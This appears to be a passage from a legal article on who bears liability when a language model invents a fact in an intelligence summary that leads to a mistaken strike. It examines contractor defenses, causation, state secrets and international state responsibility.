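In the basic version of the example, the reports are sound and the model makes up the claim. The developer would probably get no protection. It sold the Pentagon the same model that it sells to banks, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Hencely* that federal law generally does not block suits over stock products. The government did not ask for invented facts, and the developer could have reduced them without breaking its contract. Crootof writes that contractors are "indemnified from product liability", but her article appeared the day after *Hencely*, and that statement is now too broad.

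The developer's best argument would be that the deaths resulted from the military's own decisions, citing *Koohi*, which protected the makers of a warship's air-defense system. But the families would challenge the model's design, not the order to fire, and the developer made most of its design decisions before the Pentagon was involved.

The developer could also cite a case over a Marine's death in an Osprey aircraft crash. The plaintiffs blamed a filter that failed to protect the engine from an unusual, corrosive sand. The manufacturers won because the Navy had approved the filter's specifications, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*. The developer might compare unusual intelligence reports to the sand, but that argument works only if officials examined the model's design as the Navy had examined the filter's. The developer's best hope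 is therefore a record showing that an official knew how often this model invented facts and accepted the risk.

Unmodified commercial models may become less common. Vincent reported that the Pentagon had begun deploying "military-tuned" models by September 2026, and Anthropic had earlier adapted a version of Claude for national security work, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Customization alone should not protect a vendor. If the Pentagon paid to improve a model's Persian and the model invented a fact in English, the government would still have made no decision about the defect.

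### The model accurately repeats old data

Now suppose the building was a command post until 2019, the government never updated its records, and the model summarizes those records correctly. The developer would probably win without needing a contractor defense, because the model did what it was supposed to do.

The families could still cite *Brocklesby*, the landing chart case, and argue that a well-designed system would have shown how old the record was. If the records were dated but the integrator's screen omitted the dates, the screen may be defective, and the integrator would have to find an official who approved the omission. The outcome would depend on whether the software had the date and who decided not to display it.

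### The military ordered the safeguards removed

A vendor has its best chance of protection if the military ordered the change that caused the error. Suppose the model used to write "not confirmed by the source" beside doubtful claims, and the contract required the vendor to remove that phrase. Keeping the phrase would have broken the contract, just as Sikorsky would have broken its contract in *Boyle* by building a different hatch. *Boyle* should protect the vendor if the vendor disclosed the dangers it knew about, and *Yearsley* may also apply.

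Real orders may be less precise. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document seeking models with "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected. Such wording specifies a result but leaves the method to the developer. If the developer chose a training method that also made the model guess more often, the families could argue that the developer should have chosen a different one.

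The developer would also have to disclose what it knew about the side effects. Its defense would be very strong if it told officials that fewer refusals would mean more invented facts and they insisted, but it would probably lose if it stayed silent. Even if ordered to remove caveats from the summaries, it could still have warned officials separately, much as Aearo could have put a warning on the outside of the box. The crucial evidence is therefore the wording of the order and what the developer told officials before carrying it out.

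### The vendor skipped a required test

Suppose the contract required the developer to test every update on Persian reports, and it released an update without doing so. These facts are very close to those in *Hencely*, and the developer would almost certainly lose the contractor defenses, because it could have complied with both its contract and state law by running the test. Real contracts may well contain such duties. The OpenAI document lists testing and refining the models among the company's tasks, and the same heading appears in the signed agreement for classified networks, though the government redacted the text below it.

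The developer might reply that officials knew about the missing test and "expressly or tacitly approved" the update. The law firm Bracewell (2026) thinks Fluor may make a similar argument about its own conduct. In *Brinson*, the Air Force ordered the same rods again knowing that some had bent, which is much better evidence of approval than an official's silence. The developer's protection would depend on whether someone with authority knowingly waived the test.

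Even without the contractor defenses, the developer could win on causation if the missing test would not have caught the error. The families would want an expert to run that test on the same version of the model.

A vendor that falsely certifies a test also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government and whistleblowers recover money from companies that defraud the government. A competitor of 3M brought such a suit over the earplugs, which the government joined and settled in 2018. Koesters and Lemons warn that a vendor's statements about its model's accuracy could lead to similar suits. Any money recovered would go to the government and the whistleblower, not to the victims.

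### The military changed the model or ignored its limits

According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon wants the right to modify its AI systems, in some cases without the original contractor. If military engineers retrained the model and introduced the error, the developer should win, because it did not make the defective version and the retraining was the military's own conduct.

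The families would answer that the flaw was there before the retraining. Engineers could check by running the same reports through the original model many times. If the original model invents the command post about as often as the retrained one, the developer can't blame the retraining. A careful developer would therefore keep a copy of the original.

The answer is less clear if the developer retrained the model under a government contract. The National Law Review warns that the government may then claim that the new weights were "developed under contract", even if the underlying model was commercial. A developer would normally resist this claim to protect its intellectual property, but in a tort suit the claim could help it show that it was doing government work, which Aearo could not show. The developer would still have to prove that officials approved the feature that failed, because government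 funding alone does not show approval.

The military might instead use an unmodified model in a way the vendor had prohibited. If the contract allowed summaries only when an analyst checked them against the reports, and commanders dropped that step, the vendor would have a good argument that the military misused the product. In many states, however, a manufacturer remains responsible for misuse it could foresee, and a vendor could easily foresee that a busy unit would skip a slow check.

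Hosting the model weakens the vendor's argument further. OpenAI says its setup lets it independently verify that nobody crosses its contractual red lines. A vendor that can monitor use this closely will struggle to claim that it did not know about a violation. If it knew and kept the service running, a jury may conclude that it never meant the limit seriously.

The table summarizes the likely results in an American court.

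| What went wrong | Likely result for the vendor | Best contrary argument | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock model invented the claim | No contractor protection | The military tested the model and made the decision to strike | Whether an official knew how often the model invented facts and accepted the risk |
| The model accurately repeated old government data | Wins, usually because the model was not defective | The system should have shown the record's age | Whether the software had the date and who chose not to display it |
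| The military ordered caveats or refusals removed | Protected if the order was specific and the vendor disclosed the known risks | The order set a goal and the vendor chose the method | Whether the order named the change that caused the error |
| The vendor skipped a required test or fix | No contractor protection | Officials knew and approved the departure | Whether someone with authority knowingly waived the requirement |
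| The military retrained the model | Wins if the retraining caused the error | The flaw was already in the original model | Whether the original makes the same error on the same reports |
| The military exceeded the vendor's limits | Probably wins | The vendor could foresee the misuse | Whether the vendor knew and kept supplying the service |

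## Proving the case when the evidence is classified

Even if no contractor defense protects the vendor, the families have to prove what happened, and most of the evidence is on classified military networks. Courts have dismissed suits against weapons makers because the evidence was classified, without deciding whether the weapons were defective. They have also refused to hear suits that would require them to judge a decision to attack.

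### Five facts and who can prove them

In the running example, the families have to establish five facts.

| What the families must show | Records that would show it | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version wrote the summary | Logs of the model the user chose, and the developer's release history | The military and the integrator; the developer for releases |
| What the model received | The intelligence reports, the standing instructions and any fragments the software passed on | The military; the integrator for the instructions |
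| What it wrote | The saved summary | The military |
| That the analyst relied on it | A log of the files the analyst opened, messages, the target file and testimony | The military |
| That the strike would not have happened otherwise | Other intelligence on the building, the rules for approving targets and the commander's testimony | The military |

The saved summary of the reports is essential because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Without it, an expert can only run the reports through the model again and count the errors. If the model invents a command post in 3 of 1,000 attempts, that shows the error was possible, but a jury could not conclude from this alone that it happened on the day of the strike.

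In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo warns that the opacity of AI targeting systems could seriously hamper efforts to learn what went wrong, and suggests that better decision logs and audit trails would help investigators. In a tort case, the families have to show that the model invented the command post and that a careful developer would have prevented or flagged the error. They do not have to explain why the model made the error, so opacity is a smaller problem there than it may seem.

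The families will usually find it hardest to show that the strike would not have happened without the false summary. If drone video had separately convinced the team that the building was a command post, an accurate summary might not have prevented the strike. The families' best evidence would be a rule that would have prohibited the strike without the false information, or a commander's testimony that the summary was decisive.

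### When a human approval breaks the causal chain

The developer's argument that the analyst and commander made their own decisions concerns proximate cause, the requirement that the harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's carelessness. An injury can have several proximate causes, so another person's mistake does not automatically excuse the defendant.

*Cheryl Harris v. Kellogg Brown & Root Services* (2013), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, compares several states' tests for proximate cause. Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth died in a shower at a US base in Iraq in 2008 because an ungrounded pump electrified the water. His family sued the maintenance contractor, KBR, which blamed the military for housing soldiers in a building it knew had bad wiring. In Texas, carelessness is a proximate cause if it in fact led to the harm and the harm was foreseeable. In Pennsylvania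 and Tennessee, it must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. The judges found enough evidence under each test for KBR to argue that the military was a proximate cause. They saw no reason why KBR's negligence, if proven, should prevent the military from being one too. By the same logic, the military's approval of a strike should not automatically prevent an AI developer's negligence from being a proximate cause.

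Part of the Pennsylvania test helps the developer. One factor is whether the defendant created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted, and a summary hurts nobody until someone uses it. But the developer sold this model for exactly this use. Under the Restatement of Torts, another person's carelessness does not end the defendant's liability if the risk of that carelessness is what made the defendant careless. A developer creates that risk if it supplies summaries without sources, knowing that busy analysts accept them unchecked.

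The approval is much more likely to break the chain of causation if the analyst opened the reports, saw that they did not mention a command post and passed the summary on anyway. The developer would also have a good argument if the military had taken over all responsibility for checking summaries and given analysts enough time to do it. That argument is weaker if the developer knew nobody was checking them.

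### How far people defer to AI advice

Experiments can help the families show that an analyst's reliance on an AI's advice was foreseeable. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. The volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion before they made a final choice. Its advice was random, but they changed their minds most of the time when it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

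*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with a demographically similar sample of the public from several countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison with a human adviser matters because people may defer to any confident advice, not only a machine's. The participants were not trained analysts and the findings are limited, but the results suggest that military education and exposure to AI can affect how people use such advice.

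An earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that leveled off among those who knew the most. A developer could use this result to argue that it expected the military to train its analysts well. The families could answer that a short training course may teach analysts just enough to make them overconfident in the model.

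None of these experiments reproduces the running example, in which the analyst could have checked the original reports. They make it hard for a developer to claim that uncritical reliance was unforeseeable, but they cannot show that this analyst relied on the summary.

### Why the USS Stark cases never reached trial

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would endanger national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can do so in a suit between private parties. Under United States v. Reynolds (1953), the head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter before claiming the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, giving great weight to the official's opinion. If there is, the judge excludes the evidence, no matter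 how much the plaintiff needs it.

A case can continue without the secret evidence if enough remains to support the claim. But many courts will dismiss it if the secrets would have given the defendant a valid defense. Some also dismiss a case whose very subject is secret. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces a related rule to Totten v. United States (1876), in which the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim over a Civil War spy's pay.

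In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the crew. The administrator of one sailor's estate sued General Dynamics and other manufacturers over the ship's defenses, including the Phalanx anti-missile system. The Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the suit in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991). A jury would have needed to know what the Phalanx was supposed to do, whether the crew had tried to use it, and whether the manufacturers' negligence made it fail. But the Navy secretary had claimed the state secrets privilege over the system's design and test data and the captain's rules for when to fire.

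The judges refused to let the estate gather evidence because anything it found would be little better than "dockside rumor". They also saw no reason for a judge to read the secret documents in private, because any document relevant to the claim would be privileged.

The families in the Fifth Circuit's *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992) were better prepared. They offered 2,500 pages of evidence that they said was public, including statements from the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The judges accepted that it might show problems, or even wrongdoing, in how the company made and tested the Phalanx. But the evidence described the system's general limits, not how it should have performed against this particular attack. The judges added that they would have dismissed even a stronger case, because witnesses who knew secrets might reveal them during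 cross-examination.

A commercial language model should be easier to sue over than the Phalanx. The developer's training methods and test results are often trade secrets, which judges can let the other side's lawyers read under a confidentiality order. The families might therefore prove the developer was careless without classified evidence. They would still struggle to prove that this carelessness caused the strike, because the reports, the summary and the rules for approving targets are all likely to be classified. The developer could also claim that the reports did mention a command post, and a court might dismiss the case because the state secrets privilege kept the developer from proving it.

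The government does not have to claim the privilege. It could declassify the summary while protecting the reports, or formally admit that the summary was false. In his *Hencely* opinion, Justice Alito called the privilege "the option of last resort" but noted that the government had not ruled out claiming it. A vendor's exposure may therefore depend partly on whether officials want its lawyers blaming the military in open court.

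### Judging a decision to attack

The political question doctrine can end a case even if every document is public. In August 1998 the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan that President Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners said the factory made more than half of Sudan's medicines. They lost their claim for at least $50 million in the trial court. On appeal, they asked only for a retraction of the accusations and declarations that the government had wronged them.

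In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), all nine D.C. Circuit judges agreed to dismiss the case, although four preferred to do so because the claims had no serious legal basis. The majority held that courts can decide legal questions about military action, such as whether the government had authority to act, but cannot decide whether an attack was justified, even if the claim is called a tort.

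Part of the majority's reasoning in *El-Shifa* especially threatens the families' case in the running example. The factory's owners argued that the strike was a mistake because officials would not have ordered it if they had known the truth. The majority refused to guess what officials would have done with better information, since that would itself be a political judgment. The families need a jury to answer almost the same question about the commander in their case. They could distinguish *El-Shifa* by showing that the commander was applying a fixed rule about lawful targets, while the president had made a strategic choice. If the commander testified, the jury would also have less to guess.

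Relatives of two men who died in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen also lost under *El-Shifa*. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda. When three strangers came to see him, he brought Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a local policeman, to the meeting for protection. According to the relatives, a US drone then killed all five. The relatives asked only for a declaration that the strike was illegal, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017) that judges could not review the strike. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, the American Society of International Law reported.

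Judge Brown, who wrote the opinion, considered herself bound by precedent but added a separate opinion regretting the result. She thought *El-Shifa* made sense for a rare military response but not for a drone program that might repeat the same procedure thousands of times. She called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the executive if judges did not. Her objection applies well to AI targeting, which also repeats a standard procedure at high speed.

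### When the defendant is a contractor

Courts have more freedom in suits against companies, which are not a branch of government. In *Harris*, the shower case, the judges first asked how closely the military controlled the work of the contractor, KBR. If a contractor simply followed an order, a court can't judge its conduct without also judging the order. KBR had considerable discretion over its repairs, so the family's claims could proceed.

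The judges then considered KBR's defenses. If KBR argued, for example, that the military alone had caused the death by installing the pump, a jury could decide who installed it without judging military strategy. But if KBR argued that it shared the blame with the military, the result depended on state law. In Texas and Tennessee, the jury would have to divide the damages according to fault, which would mean judging the military's decision to house soldiers in that building. The court would therefore have to exclude those damages, though the rest of the case could continue. Under the Pennsylvania law that applied at the time, the family could collect all the damages from KBR, so no jury would have to measure the military's share of the fault.

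California, where several leading developers are based, would fall in between. Each defendant there generally pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, such as compensation for losing a parent's companionship, but can be held liable for all the economic losses, such as the parent's income. If a court followed *Harris*, the families might recover only lost income, which could be small if the victims were poor.

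The families' safest approach is to avoid criticizing the military and argue that the commander acted reasonably on false information for which the developer was responsible. The developer would answer that the analyst should have opened the reports. A court might treat that failure as an ordinary individual mistake, which a jury can assess. If commanders had deliberately shortened reviews to strike more targets, the failure to open them would look much more like a military judgment.

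*Hencely* narrowed preemption but did not limit the political question doctrine, the ground on which the Fourth Circuit ruled against the burn pit plaintiffs in *In re KBR, Inc.* (2018). The parties had exchanged more than 5.8 million pages and questioned 34 witnesses about the military's control over KBR. The court concluded that the military had made the crucial decisions about the pits. That ruling does not depend on the preemption test that the Supreme Court rejected in 2026.

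Fluor has failed with this argument so far. The trial judge denied its request to dismiss the case (U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina, *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation*). In 2024 the appeals court agreed, saying it did "not yet appear" that the case would require judging military decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*). That wording leaves Fluor room to try again if the trial turns into a dispute about the Army's choices. A vendor selling an off-the-shelf model would have a harder time making the argument, because the military had little control over the model's design.

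Appeals courts also disagree about whether judges can hear claims over a contractor's unlawful acts when the military controlled those acts. The Fourth Circuit held in 2016 that they can. The D.C. Circuit objected that this requires a court to decide the case before deciding whether it can hear it. The disagreement matters in torture cases, but the Fourth Circuit's rule would probably not help families suing over an honest mistake.

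### What an official investigation can supply

Hencely avoided much of this difficulty because he could use a report by Army investigators, who had interviewed Fluor's staff and blamed the company's failures for the attack. Fluor did not dispute that the Army had reached this conclusion. A private plaintiff could hardly have interviewed everyone on a base in Afghanistan, and without the report Hencely would have struggled to show that the military had not authorized Fluor's conduct.

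Federal rules generally allow a civil jury to consider the findings of an official investigation unless there is reason to distrust them. In Beech Aircraft v. Rainey (1988), which concerned a fatal Navy training flight, the Supreme Court held that these findings can include investigators' conclusions. The other side can still challenge the findings. Maseth's family also had a public report on his death, issued in 2009 by the Pentagon's inspector general and cited in the Justice Department's brief *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. Cheryl Harris* (2014).

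An official report can also help the manufacturer. In the Stark case, Navy investigators blamed the captain's failure to recognize the threat, poor watchkeeping, unready weapons and the failure to warn off the jet with radar. They did not list a design defect among the main causes. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, argues that when AI contributes to civilian deaths, society is likely to punish operators, while those who create the systems face little accountability. In the running example, investigators might blame the analyst for not opening the reports and never ask why the model reported a command post that did not exist. Their finding would then support the developer's defense against the families.

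If the government releases no report of its investigation, as with the Minab school strike, the families may never learn that a model was involved. A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, so they cannot sue every possible vendor and look for evidence later. A court may dismiss a complaint that rests on little more than news that the military uses AI.

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but agencies can withhold properly classified material. In 2017, The New York Times began requesting the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. It had to sue to get them, and published more than 1,300 in December 2021. Families who waited that long might miss the deadline for suing a vendor.

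## State responsibility for a mistaken strike

Even if no court will hear the families, the attacking state may still owe something under international law. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, even though they are not a treaty. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

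A state commits a wrongful act when it breaches an international obligation through conduct attributable to it, meaning the law treats the conduct as the state's own. In the running example, attribution is simple, but it is much harder to say whether there was a breach, because the commander honestly believed the building was an enemy command post.

### Whose act the strike was

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is the state's conduct. The analyst who accepted the summary, the commander who approved the strike and the crew who carried it out all acted for the state, even though software advised them. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that military AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander still has to authorize the use of a weapon. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons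 as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about cyber weapons that choose their own targets. If a state's own forces deploy such a weapon, what it does is the state's act, whether or not a person approved each target.

The state would also be responsible for the analyst's conduct, because under Article 7 it answers for officials who act in their official capacity even when they disobey instructions. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2007) gives the example of two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks and shot him. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their position to do it. Responsibility is much easier to establish when an analyst skips a mandatory check. Under *Hencely*, a contractor that breaks the military's rules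 can lose its protection in an American court, but a state cannot avoid responsibility under Article 7 by showing that its own soldiers broke them.

A private company's conduct is ordinarily not attributed to the state, with two main exceptions. One is Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. Supplying a language model resembles the ticket sales much more than the policing.

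Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Control is hard to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but not for everything the contras did, because general dependence on a state is not enough, as the International Law Commission (2001) explains. A developer that trained its model for banks and hospitals would fall well outside Article 8. An integrator's engineer who ran the summaries on an officer's orders would probably fall within it. Sari and Evans think that a company running a cloud platform for a defense ministry could too, to the extent that it acts on the ministry's instructions.

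These exceptions rarely matter after an airstrike, because the strike is already the state's act. The families' government could point to the military's own failures, such as putting a model into service without measuring how often its output contains made-up facts. It would not have to show that the developer's carelessness was attributable to the attacking state. Similarly, the commission says that a host state is responsible if it fails to protect an embassy building, even though it is not responsible for the acts of private people who seize it.

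### Why these rules do not reach the vendor

The articles apply only to states. When an engineer's conduct counts as the state's, the state becomes responsible for it, but the engineer's company does not take on the state's obligations. The families' government therefore could not demand reparation from the developer under these rules, even if it could prove that the developer caused the error. If the attacking state paid reparation and wanted to recover the money from the developer, it would have to rely on its contract or on domestic law.

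Criminal law can still apply to people who work for a vendor. Sari and Evans note that in Britain it is an offense to aid or abet a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or their first protocol. One such breach is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An engineer whose model made an unexpected mistake would fall far short of that threshold.

Some non-binding standards also apply to companies. Under United Nations and OECD guidelines, businesses should respect the law of armed conflict. Almost 60 states support the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. Read broadly, it could cover a company whose language model powers Maven. The families cannot bring a claim under any of these documents.

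### The obligations the state may have breached

Three obligations in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions could be relevant to the running example. The United States has not ratified this 1977 treaty, so only the parts that reflect customary law bind American forces.

| Obligation | What it requires | Whether it binds the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Yes, as customary law |
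| Precautions in attack (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm | The treaty text does not, but the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful | No, though the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974 |

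Weapons review is the least likely to help the families. Sari and Evans conclude that a tool whose output only informs a commander is not a weapon or a means or method of attack. It could become a method of attack if other units struck whatever it nominated without a further decision. Some lawyers would review decision-support systems anyway, because the treaty's phrase "means of warfare" is arguably broader. Even then, the duty to review falls on the state, and it does not apply while a company develops a product independently of the government.

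The attacking state could not excuse a breach of the other two obligations by claiming self-defense. Self-defense can justify going to war, but both sides must follow the law of armed conflict while they fight.

### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule of distinction when its commander reasonably but wrongly believes that a target is military. The 2001 articles do not settle this, because they take no general position on whether a wrongful act requires intent, which depends on the obligation in question.

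Pacholska describes two views of the rule. Some scholars consider it objective, so an attack on civilians breaches it whatever the commander believed. They point out that the protocol makes attacking civilians a grave breach only if the attacker acts willfully, while the basic rule has no such condition, which suggests that a state can break it by accident. Others answer that "directing" an attack at someone implies some intent, and that an honest and reasonable mistake removes that intent. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in court decisions, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on violations in the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000.

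Supporters of the second view also point out that states usually make only ex gratia payments after such mistakes, which might show that they don't regard the mistakes as violations. Pacholska rejects this argument because states also make ex gratia payments after obvious violations.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats distinction as an objective rule but notes that the United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which an attack complies if the attacker reasonably believed the target was lawful. On the American view, a commander who had good reason to trust the false summary did not violate the rule.

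Crootof accepts that a state is responsible only for wrongful acts, and calls this standard appropriate. But she argues that it creates "a legal loophole for accidents", since neither international nor domestic law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. She adds that even when a state is responsible, nothing guarantees that the individual victims will receive any money.

The loophole is limited because the duty to verify a target is separate from the rule of distinction. Just Security argues that officers commit a violation if they fail to take all reasonable measures to check what they are attacking. A state might therefore be excused for mistakenly believing that a building was a command post, but not for failing to check it properly.

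In 2004, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for a strike that may have been a mistake. Eritrean aircraft had dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele in June 1998, killing dozens of civilians. The commission was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit the neighborhood, and it recognized that both aircraft's computers might have contained the same wrong targeting data. It still found Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, a false AI summary should not automatically excuse a state.

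Crootof's argument is much more convincing when the military did everything it reasonably could. If a thoroughly tested model made a rare mistake that a careful analyst would also have missed, the state took proper precautions. It would then owe nothing for the 100 deaths under the American view of distinction.

### What verifying a summary requires

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Commanders have to consider the information they have and any more they could reasonably obtain. Sari and Evans expect a headquarters that attacks a planned target at a time of its choosing to be more certain than a patrol firing back in an ambush. If the strike in the running example was planned in advance, somebody could have opened the reports, so the state probably breached its duty. If the strike was urgent, more would depend on whether the military had good reason to trust the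 model for this task.

There is no agreed standard for how accurate is accurate enough. Sari and Evans note that lawyers cannot say whether a "high level of certainty" means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A model's overall accuracy can also badly mislead a commander. Suppose a military uses a model to summarize reports on 1,000 buildings, 100 of which are military. The model correctly identifies all 100 but also wrongly reports a military use for 2 percent of the other 900. Of the 118 buildings it describes as military, 18, or about 15 percent, are civilian. A commander who had heard only that the model was wrong about 2 percent of the time would have little idea of this risk. Proper verification therefore needs to measure the error rate among the buildings that the model labels as military, using realistic documents.

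Testing once is not enough, because a model's performance can decline when the documents or the conflict change. Sari and Evans add that operators have to keep monitoring the system, and that designers have to give operators the information they need to be confident that it works lawfully.

The design of the screen is therefore legally important. If the source passage appears beside each claim, an analyst can check it in seconds, and the state can hardly argue that the check was not feasible. A state that bought a tool without this feature might argue that its analysts had no time to search the reports. The counterargument should be that the state chose both the tool and the pace, though no court has ruled on it.

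A mistake is also harder to excuse when it keeps happening. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, examined the US military's casualty assessments that The New York Times had sued to obtain. They found that many errors were the predictable result of a system that did too little to learn from earlier ones. They argue that the law should emphasize states' obligation to correct such systems, which they expect to prevent more deaths than prosecuting individuals. Their article does not cover AI, but a footnote raises the question of whether states must detect and fix errors in AI systems. If a military kept using a model unchanged after it had identified several command posts that did not exist, the next such mistake would hardly be reasonable.

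Finding such patterns requires an investigation. Just Security argues that customary law obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations, even before anyone has confirmed them. A military that does not save its AI summaries would struggle to investigate properly.

### Reparation and who can claim it

If there was a breach, Article 31 requires the state to make full reparation for the injury it caused, which can take three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, which is impossible when someone has died. Compensation covers financial losses, such as medical bills and a parent's lost income. Satisfaction covers harm that money cannot repair, and may be an apology or an acknowledgment of the breach. The state may also have to guarantee that it will not repeat the act. After an AI error, this could include withdrawing the model or requiring analysts to check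 its sources.

Under Article 32, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to make reparation, so the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act would not remove this obligation.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to the conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol to pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States is not bound by Article 91, but it joined a 1907 Hague Convention that contains almost the same rule for violations of that convention's regulations on land warfare. Both treaties make a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, apparently even off duty.

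The main difficulty for the families is that these claims traditionally belong to their government, which can decide not to claim, accept a small settlement or keep the money. Article 33 leaves open whether individuals have rights of their own, and courts in Germany and Japan have refused to let individual victims of war claim under the treaty rules. Suing in a third country rarely works, because states are generally immune in each other's courts for what their armed forces do in war. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, contrasts this reliance on governments with human rights and investment law, where the injured party can bring the claim.

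If the families' own government has collapsed or will not act, another state can sometimes demand reparation for them. Article 48 allows this for obligations owed to the international community as a whole. But no international court has automatic power over such disputes. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, so governments often negotiate instead, as Iran and the United States did over the airliner that the US Navy shot down in 1988.

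### When the vendor's home state answers

When American forces use an American model, the vendor's home state is also the attacker. But vendors also sell to foreign militaries. Suppose another country's army used a US developer's model to carry out the strike in the running example.

Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the helping state knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. A private company's sale is not in itself an act of the company's home state, so the home government must have contributed something, such as money, intelligence or arguably an export license. The International Law Commission says the government must also have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. Its help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential. In 1984, for instance,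 Iran protested that Britain was giving Iraq financial and military aid, which it said included chemical weapons that Iraq used against Iranian troops.

An honest mistake will almost never meet these conditions, because nobody in either government knew that the summary was false. That might change if the home state learned that its customer routinely bombed whatever the model flagged, and then approved more sales, but it would still be difficult to prove that officials intended to help with unlawful strikes. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, so some lawyers think it should be enough that officials were practically certain what would happen.

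Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions, could impose a broader duty. States must "respect and ensure respect" for the conventions, and Sari and Evans describe three readings of those words:

- On the narrowest, a state only has to control its own forces and others acting under its direction.
- Britain's reading also covers everyone within its jurisdiction, including companies.
- On the broadest, which the International Court of Justice has endorsed, a state must also take appropriate measures to stop violations by other states.

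The broadest reading would matter most for AI exports. It would require a vendor's home state to take reasonable steps to prevent the customer's violations, even if the state never intended to assist them, so export officials would have a reason to ask how the customer checks a model's output. In April 2024, in a case about German arms exports to Israel, the court reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms that the recipient might use to violate the conventions, but it did not order Germany to stop. The United States, where most leading vendors are based, rejects the broadest reading.

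In practice, Britain's reading may not make the government supervise AI developers much more closely. The duty is to ensure respect for the rules of armed conflict, and, as Sari and Evans point out, hardly any of those rules apply to designing a product.

### War torts

Crootof wants states to pay for civilian harm whether or not they broke the law. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) focused on autonomous weapons, which might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. It limited state liability to serious violations of the law of armed conflict. A second article with the same main title (Crootof 2022) extended liability to lawful acts. War crimes trials would continue alongside this system, much as a drunk driver can face both a prosecution and a civil suit.

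Crootof's *Implementing War Torts* (2023) discusses the choices in designing a war torts system. Claims could go to an international tribunal, a claims commission, a victims' fund, domestic courts or some combination. The designers would also have to decide who can claim and against whom, which injuries count, what claimants must prove, what defenses to allow and what remedies to offer.

Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the families in the running example would have to show only that their relatives were civilians and that the state's strike killed them. They would not need the classified summary or the commander's testimony, because the reason for the mistake would not matter. If the families had to prove carelessness, most of the problems with secret evidence would return. A victims' fund might pay soonest, but a state that contributed the same amount regardless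 of how many civilians it killed would have little financial reason to be careful.

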